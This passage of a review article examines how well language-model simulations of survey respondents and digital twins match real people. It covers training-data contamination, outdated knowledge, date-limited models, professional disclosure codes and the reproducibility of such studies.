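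The simulated questionnaires are easy to tell from a real sample. Two random resamples of the human respondents differed by only 0.007 in alpha, about a tenth of the method's error on the same questions. Huang and colleagues also didn't test any method that works without a language model. When the questions are familiar and only the country is new, a researcher could assume that answers are related in the same way as in the training countries, and this might work well. Both sets of questions also come from scales whose items are meant to be related. Relations between separate topics, like vaccines and banks, are weaker and harder to guess from the wording.

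### Twins of particular people

FullRespondent-LLM is designed to generate completed questionnaires that could have come from a real person. A digital twin has a harder task because it must match the answers of one identifiable person.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building and testing twins. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over four waves, which took each person almost two and a half hours in total. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments on biases in judgement. In the last wave, the researchers repeated the experiments and a pricing study to measure how consistently people answer the same question.

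The twins scored 71.7% on held-out questions, with partial credit for near misses on numerical scales. People matched their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time, and random guessing scored 59.2%. The twins' relative accuracy, their score divided by people's own, was 88%, but they covered only 56% of the distance between guessing and a person's own consistency.

Some of the twins' errors would matter a lot in an opinion poll. About 45% of the participants supported increased deportations of people in the United States illegally, compared with 26% of their twins. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, about 10% of participants and 99% of twins gave the correct answer.

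*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports a larger, later test, in which 1,784 of the same participants returned for 19 new preregistered studies. The paper appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring algorithms. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of one person's earlier answers in the prompt. The researchers also tested the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no information about the person.

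| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random guessing | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Hundreds of extra answers barely improved accuracy, but they did raise the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who give higher answers also give higher answers.

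The two measures can diverge because twins can rank people correctly and still get each person's answer wrong. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that knows only demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins identify who feels less in control. A correct ranking is useful for choosing which customers to contact first, but much less so for estimating how many people feel out of control.

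A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variance in people's answers. No model could account for all of the rest, because people don't answer consistently themselves. The twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which is about how far the average of a random sample of five people would typically miss, or eight to ten people if the figure is treated as a root mean square, as the researchers do. Each twin was given over 500 answers from the person it was meant to represent.

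Changing the setup didn't help much. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, other temperatures, shorter summaries, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' data, but the best correlation was 0.232. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the exact figure may be out of date.

### Five ways in which twins distort people

The researchers looked for patterns in the errors and describe five:

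- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information (an average gap of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the real people (0.252).
- **Stereotyping.** They were closer still to the answers based only on demographics (0.132), despite the hundreds of other answers in the prompt.
- **Uneven accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
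- **Ideological bias.** They trusted other people more than their humans did, looked more favourably on regulation of fees, and were more comfortable with hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
- **Excessive rationality.** They knew facts that their humans didn't and made fewer errors of judgement.

The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it looks. Two sets of answers from the same language model tend to be similar, while human answers include a lot of random variation that no model can predict. A twin's answers might therefore be closer to the demographic version's than to the person's, even if the twin used the personal information well. The two versions were almost equally accurate, which is better evidence that the extra answers had little influence.

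The fifth distortion has an exception. The twins didn't show the default effect (people's tendency to keep whatever option is already selected) in a newly designed experiment, but they showed it strongly in a classic one, probably because the model's training data described the classic experiment. A company that tests its twins on famous studies could therefore conclude that they behave like people when they are only reproducing published results.

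Instead of using a long prompt, a researcher can change the model's weights slightly for each person. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) first train one shared set of LoRA weights on everyone's survey answers, then learn a small correction for each respondent, usually from 20 to 40 answers. Learning a full set of weights from so little data would risk memorising the answers, so the correction mostly adjusts how strongly each person's model uses the shared patterns. They report that this method predicts unseen answers at least as well as earlier methods with far more weights per person. They compare it with other personalised models, so the comparison doesn't show whether personalisation itself helps much.

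### Why the interview-based agents scored higher

Much of the optimism about twins comes from the work of Park and colleagues, who in 2024 built agents from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. Simile, a company based on that work, has since raised $100 million. The agents' best-known score is 85% on the General Social Survey. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* also gives correlations of 0.80 on personality tests and 0.66 in economic games.

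Toubia and colleagues explain that the 85% means the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, the agents get 68% right. IBM's article wrongly presents the 85% as the share of answers that the agents got right. The comparable figure for Twin-2K-500 is 88%, so the two projects did about equally well on this measure.

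The correlations in the two projects are not comparable, because Park and colleagues calculated one for each person across questions, whereas *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* uses one for each question across people. Suppose the average answers to three questions are 6, 4 and 2. Ana answers 7, 4, 2, Ben answers 5, 4, 2, and a model predicts 6, 4, 2 for everyone. Across questions, the model's correlation with each of them is at least 0.98, even though its predictions capture none of the difference between Ana and Ben. Survey researchers usually study differences between people, such as who is more likely to vote for a candidate, so the correlation across people is the relevant one.

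The tests also differed in difficulty. The General Social Survey is old and famous, and a two-hour interview may touch on many of its subjects. The data are not public, so nobody outside the project can check how much the interviews overlapped with the questions. The 19 later studies, by contrast, included many new questions. Interviews may be a better source than questionnaires, since people mention things that no survey asks about, but we can't tell from the published figures. We can't tell from Pew's and Verasight's tests of simulated populations either, because those mainly measured the accuracy of totals.

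### Models trained on experiments and behaviour

Twins usually run on general-purpose assistants. Several teams have instead trained models on records of what people chose or answered in experiments.

The best known is Centaur, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned to predict a participant's next choice from their earlier ones. Its training data, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Ziems and colleagues found that scale hardly helps on some of these experiments.

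Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, criticise this approach because such a model can learn shortcuts that work only in the tasks it has seen. For example, a participant who has pressed the left button ten times will probably press it again, and a model can predict that without learning anything about why people choose as they do. Results on new tasks in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* give the criticism some support. Twins built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT, though the paper notes that Centaur's older Llama base or the prompt format might be to blame. A simpler objection for survey work is that Psych-101 doesn't record participants' demographics, so Centaur can't have learned from it how the answers of old and young people differ.

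Socrates is closer to survey research. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained it on SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The experiments used nationally representative American samples and mostly asked participants to read some text and then give ratings or yes/no answers. The model predicts each answer from the person's demographics, the text and the question.

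Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with contrastive training, which shows the model two answers and rewards it for preferring the one the described person gave.

| Model | Individual accuracy | Distance from real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, before training | 72.9% | 0.205 |
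| After ordinary fine-tuning | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| After contrastive training | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Equal chance for every answer | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Resample of the real answers | – | 0.125 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the avoidable distance but made individual predictions worse. This is the conflict described earlier between guessing the typical answer and reproducing the real spread. Contrastive training also reduced the distance, but it improved individual predictions only slightly.

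As with survey fine-tuning, the gains were much larger on familiar material. When Kolluri and colleagues held out some of an experiment's texts but trained on the same outcome question with other texts, the distance for a Llama model fell from 0.219 to 0.063. When they held out outcome questions from a familiar experiment, it fell less, from 0.224 to 0.114. For wholly new experiments, the model's best result was a distance of 0.153.

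### Chiron

Chiron, the model that Ye and colleagues released in November 2026, combines three kinds of training in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters:

- From a person's writing or questionnaire answers, it estimates scores on 109 psychological traits and attitudes, such as anxiety or need for achievement.
- From some of a person's answers, it predicts others that the researchers have hidden.
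- For a given experiment, it generates the answers of a whole group of participants.

Chiron predicted hidden answers with an average accuracy of 0.504 across 29 subject areas, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the untrained Qwen model scored between 0.382 and 0.418. Familiarity with the subject areas again explains much of the lead. In the 25 areas included in its prediction training, Chiron scored 0.522 and the best other model scored 0.425, a lead of about 10 points. In the four areas not included, Chiron scored 0.391 and the best other model scored 0.370, a lead of about 2 points.

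Chiron's results on experiments are more impressive. In 15 studies left out of training, its errors in standardised effect sizes averaged 0.22, compared with 0.80 for the untrained model and 1.25 to 3.90 for the three frontier models. A standardised effect is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of answers within them. If a model gets the difference right but produces only a quarter of the real spread, the effect appears to be four times its real size. Restoring the spread therefore removes much of the error, even if the model is no better at predicting the difference between groups. Chiron also correctly identified 14 comparisons in which people showed no significant effect, while the other models identified 2 to 5. But it detected only 20 of the real effects, compared with their 29 to 31, so its total number of correct answers was about the same.

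Chiron's training data on groups limits how well it can reproduce one person's whole set of answers. Few psychologists publish their participants' individual answers, so Ye and colleagues had to construct some. They took answers from several language models and edited them until the averages, spreads and effects matched the published ones. Those statistics contain little information about which answers go together in one person, so the combinations in the constructed data come mostly from the language models.

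### Good distributions or good individuals?

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on 12 tasks, including economic games, a 50-question personality test and an economics contest. Where possible, it scored each model on both individuals and distributions.

General-purpose models' answers varied too little. Averaged over nine tasks, the leading ones had 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation, whereas Centaur had 93%. Centaur ranked second of 20 models at matching the distribution of human answers but 18th at matching individuals' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third on individuals and ninth on distributions. Only Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on both, and neither has special training on behaviour.

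The averages don't show a difference that matters for predicting a person's whole set of answers. The models predicted an answer on the personality test from demographics alone in one task, and from demographics plus the person's answers to all the other questions in another. The table shows the distance between the models' predictions and the real distribution, and a resample of the human answers would have a distance of 0.26.

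| Model | Correct, demographics only | Distance, demographics only | Correct, with other answers | Distance, with other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 0.73 | 49.0% | 0.34 |
| Centaur | 24.7% | 0.43 | 36.1% | 0.49 |
| Socrates (Llama, ordinary fine-tuning) | 24.0% | 0.55 | 24.0% | 0.67 |

Given only demographics, the behavioural models produced more realistic distributions. Given a person's other answers as well, Claude Opus 5 did better on both measures. Socrates did not improve with the extra answers, probably because its training examples never included a person's other answers. A contrastively trained version based on Qwen did use them, and reached 38%. Real answers from the same person seem to restore much of the variety that assistants otherwise lack, at least on a personality test whose questions overlap heavily.

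Huang, Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models on 649,394 examples of games, personality answers and research papers. The models' distributions improved by 46% to 63% and their individual predictions by 4% to 12%. Fine-tuning can therefore improve both at once, but the training examples covered nearly the same kinds of task as the test.

### How far this carries over to opinion surveys

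Very little of this evidence concerns public opinion directly. The survey part of BehaviorBench is a personality test. The four areas Chiron had not trained on are about personality and career interests, and its training included the World Values Survey. FullRespondent-LLM's results come from questions about values and teaching.

One answer is relatively easy to predict from others in a personality test, because test designers deliberately write several versions of nearly the same question. An opinion survey, by contrast, may ask about immigration, interest rates and a local hospital. The links between such answers also change over time, whereas personality traits are much more stable. For example, trust in vaccines can become more partisan within a year or two, and a model trained on older questionnaires would reproduce the old correlation.

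The twin studies provide the most direct reason for caution. The correlation between twins and the people they simulated was significantly lower on political outcomes, and lower again where one answer was more socially acceptable than another. Much opinion research involves questions of these kinds.

A model that predicts experimental effects well, as GPT-4 did earlier, may still get levels of opinion wrong. Of the behavioural datasets, SocSci210 is the closest to an opinion survey, because representative samples of the public answered its closed questions. But it covers only Americans, and Socrates learned from it one answer at a time.

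A survey organisation with a panel could run the missing test, because it has the same people's answers on many topics over several years. It could train a model on the older waves, simulate the next one, and compare the correlations between topics in the simulated answers with those in its members' real answers. The baseline to beat would be the previous year's correlations.

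## Can a model report current opinion, or only results already published?

A language model's training text ends at a cutoff date, which causes two problems for survey research. One is contamination, where the training text includes a survey's published results, so a test on that survey overstates how well the model would do on a new one. The other is staleness, where the training text contains nothing about what has changed since the cutoff.

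Suppose polls published in March put support for a policy at 44%, and a model's training text ends in April. By December, support has fallen to 36%. When a researcher tests the model on the March polls, it answers 44% and gets a perfect score. When a client asks about December, it probably still answers 44%, which is eight points too high.

The leading models can estimate poll results that weren't in their training data, but only about as accurately as a poll of a few dozen randomly chosen people. Tests on old surveys can't establish this ability, because the models may have been trained on the published results.

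### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, work out when a test score is a fair guide to a model's performance elsewhere. They call the condition "no training leakage". In simplified form,

measured error − expected error = average of (w − 1) × error

The average covers all the questions the user cares about. If the model has read a question's results, w is the share of test questions whose results it has read, divided by the share of such questions among all those the user cares about. If the model has not read the results, w is the same ratio for questions with unread results.

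Suppose a model has read the results of 20% of the questions that matter to a pollster. It misses those by 2 points and the rest by 10, so the pollster should expect an average error of 8.4 points. If 90% of the test questions come from famous surveys the model has read, its average error on the test is only 2.8 points. Here w is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for the questions it has read and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for the rest, so the formula gives the difference between the test error and the pollster's error as 0.2 × 3.5 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.875) × 10 = −5.6 points.

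Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted-variable bias in a regression. The omitted variable is which results were in the model's training data. The researcher can't see it, and it is related both to which questions are in the test and to how well the model does on them.

A survey organisation usually wants answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. The model can't have read those results, so it must be tested on results it hasn't read. Results it has read can still be a fair test for other uses. For example, a random sample of survey questions from the 1990s fairly measures how well a model reproduces survey results from that decade.

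If a developer publishes a model's weights on a known date and never changes them, results that appear later can't be in the training data. A test of that model must use only these later results, or confidential ones that were never public. Ludwig and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, because their training data is secret and the companies may keep training them. For surveys, though, researchers can record a closed model's predictions before any interviews take place, so the results can't be in its training data, whatever its cutoff.

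### Why old public surveys mislead

In Bang and colleagues' study, the best model was worth over four times as many respondents on the General Social Survey as on any other survey programme, which they consider a possible sign of memorisation. Using recent waves helps only if they are newer than the model. Chen and colleagues used the General Social Survey's 2016 to 2024 waves and say this only partially reduces contamination.

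Asking a model whether it remembers the results is a poor check, because results it can't recite can still influence it. Huang and Lee asked three models ten times for the published 2022 results on each of their two vaccine questions, and every reply said the model didn't recall them. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports the same outcome in 180 attempts with other surveys. When the researchers instead asked which source an estimate rested on, 30 of 90 replies named the right organisation. This doesn't prove memorisation, since a model might guess the organisation from the topic.

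Ludwig and colleagues checked more directly by giving GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. It completed 344 of them word for word, and still completed 330 when told to ignore information from after the bill's introduction. GPT-4o's 91.2% accuracy in predicting whether bills would pass the House is weaker evidence of leakage, because predicting failure every time would have been right for 92.6%.

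Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't fully work in forecasting either. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about real events and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in accuracy between events before and after the models' training cutoffs, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, the topics closest to opinion polling.

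The later events might have been harder to predict, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On events after both cutoffs, DeepSeek had no advantage (0.23 against 0.21). Survey researchers could use the same design, which separates memorisation from difficulty better than comparing one model's results before and after its cutoff.

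Researchers also need to distinguish held-out questions from post-cutoff questions. A held-out question is one the researcher kept out of the prompt or the survey training, but its results may still be in the underlying model's training data. A post-cutoff question is one a pollster asked after all of the model's training data ended. Suh and colleagues, for instance, tested their survey-trained models on 500 Pew questions that were held out but already public.

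In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), Jia, Sharma and colleagues built personas from Dutch panel members' answers before 2023 and tested them on "post-cutoff" answers from 2023 and 2024. The cutoff applies only to the data used to build the personas. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, came out later and may have been trained on results from those years. Comparisons between personas are safer, because any results a model memorised were available to all of its personas. In one such comparison, adding a profile and relevant earlier answers to a person's background details raised GPT-5.4's exact matches from 50.7% to 53.1%.

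Old surveys are still useful for choosing between models. Bang and colleagues ranked 16 models on old surveys and again on polls conducted after the models were trained, and the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98). The models were no less accurate on the new polls, but most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where models do better, so the comparison doesn't show how much contamination inflates scores on old surveys in general.

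### Which remedies fix which problem?

| Remedy | Contamination | Staleness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model with a known date, tested on later surveys | Prevents it | Doesn't help |
| Model trained only on text up to a chosen date | Prevents it for later surveys | Makes it worse if the date is old |
| Predictions recorded before interviews begin | Prevents it | Measures it but doesn't fix it |
| Web search | Can bring it back | Can reduce it |
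| Recent poll results in the prompt | Can bring it back if they include the answer | Helps a little |

### Models that stop at a chosen date

Researchers in finance have built most of the date-limited models, because a model trained on text about a stock's rise will appear to have predicted it. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models, each only on text available by its cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024.

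Every later stage of training must also keep to the cutoff date. If developers used examples written in 2025 to teach a model with a 2015 cutoff to follow instructions, the model would learn about later events. DatedGPT therefore based each model's instruction examples on documents from that model's cutoff year, then checked the cutoffs by measuring how well each model predicted text from different years.

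*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar check on several historical models, which needed 19% to 42% more bits to encode text from after their cutoffs. Changes in language over time could also cause such a rise, so it is consistent with a clean cutoff but doesn't prove one.

The main drawback of date-limited models is that they are weak. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, while Yi 1.5 34B, an ordinary open model from 2024, was trained on 36 times as many. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the time limit reduces performance. It suggests comparing a date-limited model with an unrestricted one of similar size to estimate how much leaked knowledge contributes. A survey researcher could do this with a model with a 2019 cutoff and the 2022 General Social Survey, though differences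 in the two models' training would make the estimate less reliable.

Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned only from English text published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people today converse with Talkie, but they caution that this doesn't establish what people believed at the time. The books, newspapers and patents it learned from mostly record the views of people who got published, and there were no modern opinion polls before 1930 to correct for that.

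### Testing on new questions

The cleanest test is to make predictions after a questionnaire is final but before the first interview. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* did this with the 2026 Baltimore Area Survey. The study built 1,271 simulated respondents from the previous year's participants by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to 258 questions. It registered its predictions, hypotheses and tests in July 2026, before fieldwork.

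A survey conducted after a model's training cutoff can still repeat older questions. Of the 22 questions in the main test, nine were completely new, three had new answer scales, and ten had appeared in the 2024 survey. Because the model's training data might have included the 2024 results, the researchers repeated the analysis without those ten questions. The rank correlation between predicted and real average answers rose from 0.71 to 0.80, so exposure to the earlier results doesn't explain the model's success.

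Six further questions show how a model can look better than it is by repeating old answers. They were identical to questions from 2025, and the prompts included the participants' 2025 answers. Every simulated respondent with a valid earlier answer repeated it. Because opinion had barely changed, the simulated answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones on all six. The researchers had kept these questions out of the main test, where copying would have counted as prediction.

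Registration also exposed a mistake in the code behind the registered predictions, which had discarded valid answers to four questions. The team had stored the model's original replies, so they could correct the predictions without generating new replies, and they published both versions. The correction changed one of the six conclusions for the main model, making the differences between employed and unemployed residents significant.

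The correlation of 0.71 is imprecise because it is based on only 22 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.90. Bang and colleagues collected far more questions by using published polls, but this is a weaker safeguard for closed models because it relies on the companies not having added newer data. To avoid adjusting their method until it fit the test, they also fixed their procedure before running it once on 126 questions from two later polls. The GPT and Claude models were worth 12 to 33 respondents on these questions, so their earlier results largely held up.

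### Bringing a model up to date

For many questions, outdated data matters little. The Baltimore survey asked 44 questions in both 2025 and 2026, and the ranking of their average answers hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98). A shift that affects every question can leave the ranking unchanged, but this stability suggests that most of the model's errors on new questions were not caused by outdated data.

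Outdated information matters more for topical questions, such as the one about recent events in Venezuela that THESEUS got badly wrong. Ziems and colleagues note that language models are weak at predicting change over time, so a model can't reliably make up for missing news by extrapolating.

There is little evidence from opinion research that internet search, the obvious remedy for outdated training data, helps models report current opinion. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used near-daily predictions that language models made during the 2024 US presidential campaign. All nine model versions that could be scored overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably, typically by 10 to 15 points, and those with internet access were not consistently more accurate. Outdated information is unlikely to explain the overestimates, because Harris's ratings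 had been lower before the campaign. These models are now very old, and current ones use search much better.

A model that can search the web can also find the answers to the questions it is being tested on. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that search the web while answering medical exam questions. On one set of questions, the main system was right 97.5% of the time when it had found a page containing the answer, and 84.4% of the time when it had found only links to sites that host such questions. They estimate that such leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. They recommend blocking access to the answers, recording every search, and keeping some test questions private.

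A model with search may find the published answer to a survey question. That may be what a client wants, as with this month's presidential approval, but it is a fault in a test, because the accuracy then comes from the pollster's interviews and doesn't show how the model would do on a question nobody has asked. Researchers can test a model with search by recording its predictions before fieldwork, when it can read the latest news and polls but not the results it has to predict.

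A researcher can put recent poll results in the prompt instead of letting the model search. Bang and colleagues tried this on 206 questions from a weekly American poll. The table shows how many respondents each model was equivalent to.

| Results in the prompt | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 24 |
| Other pollsters, same week | 31 | 27 |
| Same pollster, previous week | 33 | 27 |
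| Other questions in the same survey | 54 | 49 |

Recent results from other surveys barely helped, so the large gain in the last row can't come mainly from information about current opinion. Some of it may come from quirks that all of the poll's results share, as in the THESEUS test, so the model may partly be getting better at predicting the poll's results rather than public opinion. The best update for a repeated question is its own previous result, which predicted the new result far better than any model that wasn't given it.

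### What a survey-specific model would need

A model built for surveys would need **a dated training corpus**. The underlying model's text, the post-training data and the survey data each have a cutoff, and the latest of the three determines which questions are post-cutoff. A 2026 open model trained on surveys that end in 2022 therefore doesn't have a 2022 cutoff. Starting from a date-limited model would make the cutoff much clearer, but today's are probably too weak. A strong open model with fixed weights is more practical, since its release date sets an outer limit on the cutoff even if its training text is undocumented.

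The model's builders would also need **a record of the surveys it was trained on**, with the wording and fieldwork dates of each question. A tester could then separate new questions from repeated and reworded ones. The record can't cover surveys described in the web text used to train the underlying model, so tests on new questions would still be needed.

The third requirement is **a schedule of updates, each tested on new questions**. Once an update trains the model on the answers to the latest surveys, those surveys can no longer test its predictions. Each version therefore needs to be tested on questions that pollsters ask after its training ends. A survey organisation has an advantage because it writes new questions anyway and can record the model's predictions before each survey.

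The tests have to be large enough to show whether an update helped. Suppose a model's error averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points across questions. The average over 22 questions then has a standard error of 5/√22 = 1.1 points, so a test of that size couldn't reliably detect a rise in average error from 5 to 6 points. With 250 questions, the standard error falls to 0.3. Few organisations write that many new questions for one survey, so most would have to combine several surveys or share their tests.

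## What must be disclosed about the model, and can a study be repeated?

A reader can judge an ordinary poll from a few facts, such as who took part, how the pollster found them and what the questions were. Synthetic responses also depend on a model, so anyone who wants to check or repeat a study needs information at three levels:

- The study: the prompts, the profiles, settings such as temperature, and how the researcher validated the answers.
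- The model: its exact version, whether its weights are available, what text it learned from, and its post-training.
- The product: if a vendor supplied the answers, what it shows its clients about the system and its accuracy.

Researchers can document their own study, but only a model's developer can disclose its training data, and only a vendor knows how its product works. Professional rules now cover the study reasonably well but require very little disclosure about the model. They require the least from researchers who buy synthetic responses from a vendor that keeps its methods secret.

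### What AAPOR requires

In June 2026, AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) to deal with generated answers. The Code now defines participants and respondents as human beings, which excludes silicon samples and digital twins. Researchers who include such cases in a study of public opinion must identify them as AI-created. Researchers also shouldn't use words such as "poll" and "survey" for AI-created data, because these words imply that the data come mainly from people.

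When they release results, researchers have to state:

- whether the sample is a probability sample, a non-probability sample, AI-generated or a mixture, and, for a mixture, that not all participants were human;
- how they generated any AI responses;
- how many human responses came from each source;
- what task the AI performed, and at which steps researchers validated its output.

AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* repeats these points as a checklist. For the last one, "unknown" is an acceptable answer.

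The Code doesn't explicitly require researchers to name the model that generated the responses, though it does require them to disclose instructions to chatbots, which arguably include prompts. If researchers use software or an AI platform to code answers automatically, however, they must disclose its name and settings.

Rothschild and colleagues include the model's name among the "enhanced" disclosures they recommend in their report for AAPOR. They consider these disclosures necessary for reproducibility and urge journals to require them.

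| Subject | What the researcher reports |
|---|---|
| Access | Direct connection, the developer's own chatbot or another company's product; dates of use; whether the system remembered earlier exchanges |
| Model | Name, version, open or proprietary; any fine-tuning and the data used for it |
| Instructions | Prompts, system-wide instructions, and any documents the model could consult |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, number of runs and other non-default choices |
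| Reasons and risks | Why the researcher chose this model, and its known biases |
| Code | Scripts that ran the model, where feasible |

Researchers who use a vendor's product can skip the questions about the model and its prompts if they report that the vendor doesn't disclose these details. This is fair to researchers, who can't report what a vendor keeps secret, but it gives vendors little reason to be open. Rothschild and colleagues encourage vendors to publish each model's name, version and fine-tuning status, ideally in a file that clients can export, but they don't require vendors to disclose anything.

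They also advise against reporting the number of AI "instances", because these aren't independent and the number can suggest false precision. Yet their own sample disclosure statement begins with a count of 500 synthetic responses, followed by an explanation that such responses can't produce a margin of error.

### Rules for commercial research

Most companies that sell synthetic responses work in market research, which has its own codes. More than 60 associations recognize ICC/ESOMAR (2025), the joint code of the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR. Under the code, researchers must tell clients when they use synthetic data or synthetic personas, and how much human oversight there was. When they publish findings, they must disclose whether synthetic data played a "significant role". The code doesn't define "significant", so two firms with the same mixture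 of human and generated answers could make different decisions about whether to disclose it.

Clients can also request independent checks of data collection and preparation, which may be more useful than a general description. ESOMAR offers buyers two guides, one on augmented synthetic data and one with 20 questions about AI-based services, according to Research World's *World Standards Day 2025* (2025).

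In the United States, the Insights Association has applied its existing code to synthetic data. In *Code in Action*, Courtright advises members to disclose synthetic participants fully to buyers and to make clear whether findings come from people, synthetic participants or both. Courtright also advises them not to present synthetic data as equivalent to human answers without appropriate validation.

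Unlike these codes, the international standard ISO 20252 is one against which outside auditors certify research agencies. A new edition, reported on 1 September in Daily Research News Online's *ISO Insight Standard Updated* (2026), adds requirements for AI. Insights Association's *CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard* describes these as policies on AI and automation and the monitoring of their use. Daily Research News Online's report on the draft listed translation, coding and analysis among the tasks covered. More than 400 agencies hold certificates, as Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252* notes, but they earned them under the previous edition. A certificate is evidence that an agency follows set procedures, but not that simulated answers match people's.

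### Why repeating a study fails

Nobody can repeat an ordinary poll exactly, because opinions change and the second sample contains different people. A study that uses a model should be easier to repeat, since software can run again unchanged, though hosted models, which run on a company's computers, lose much of this advantage.

Random variation in output is the least serious reason a study may not be repeatable, because averaging more runs reduces it. A low temperature also helps, but researchers can't set one on every model. *Probable but Not Valid* used a temperature of 0.7 where possible and the provider's default for the GPT-5 and GPT-6 families.

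Silent updates are harder to deal with, because averaging over more runs doesn't remove their effect. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites evidence that OpenAI's models may change even within the same version. Many model names don't identify a version. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of simulated cultural tastes, gives dated names for two of its models, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", but only "deepseek-reasoner" for the third. A provider can reassign an undated name to a newer model, so someone who repeats the study under that name may be testing a different model.

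Finally, providers retire models. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so outside researchers can no longer rerun the first silicon samples by Argyle and colleagues on the same model.

Huang and Lee's results changed within two months although the model names stayed the same, possibly because the models were updated. *Probable but Not Valid* compares successive named versions. It had 47 generative models each answer as the same 100 employees, using 68 questions about work that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 that combines the distributions of answers, the correlations between them, the reliability of a scale and two other measures.

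In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than resampling noise, and it did not score higher by more than that in any line. An organisation that switches to the newest version without testing it could therefore make its simulation worse. The count of five may exaggerate the decline, because a line with several earlier releases is more likely to include one that scored higher by chance. The score is also imprecise, since a second sample of 100 real people scored below the best models. Still, the results do not support the idea that upgrades reliably help.

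Saving a model's answers lets researchers repeat part of a study even after the model is no longer available. Researchers on the same project found that their earlier audit had incorrectly scored 13 questions on which agreement means a low score. They had kept the models' answers, so they could rescore them without running the old models again. The rescoring changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion.

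### Many defensible choices

A study can be fully documented and still mislead if the researcher tried many methods and reported the one with the best result. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much room there is for this. He took 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and the other on feelings towards Black and white Americans. He then simulated their answers in 252 ways, varying four choices:

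- the model (nine options);
- the temperature (four settings) or, for reasoning models, the amount of reasoning (two settings);
- the information about each person (none, age and gender, or an extensive profile);
- whether the model received all the questions at once, one scale at a time or one question at a time.

Any of these combinations would seem reasonable in a published study. They differed substantially in how well they ranked people, matched the distributions of answers and reproduced the correlation between the two scales. Combinations that did well on one measure often did badly on another, so a researcher could also pick the measure that favours a preferred method.

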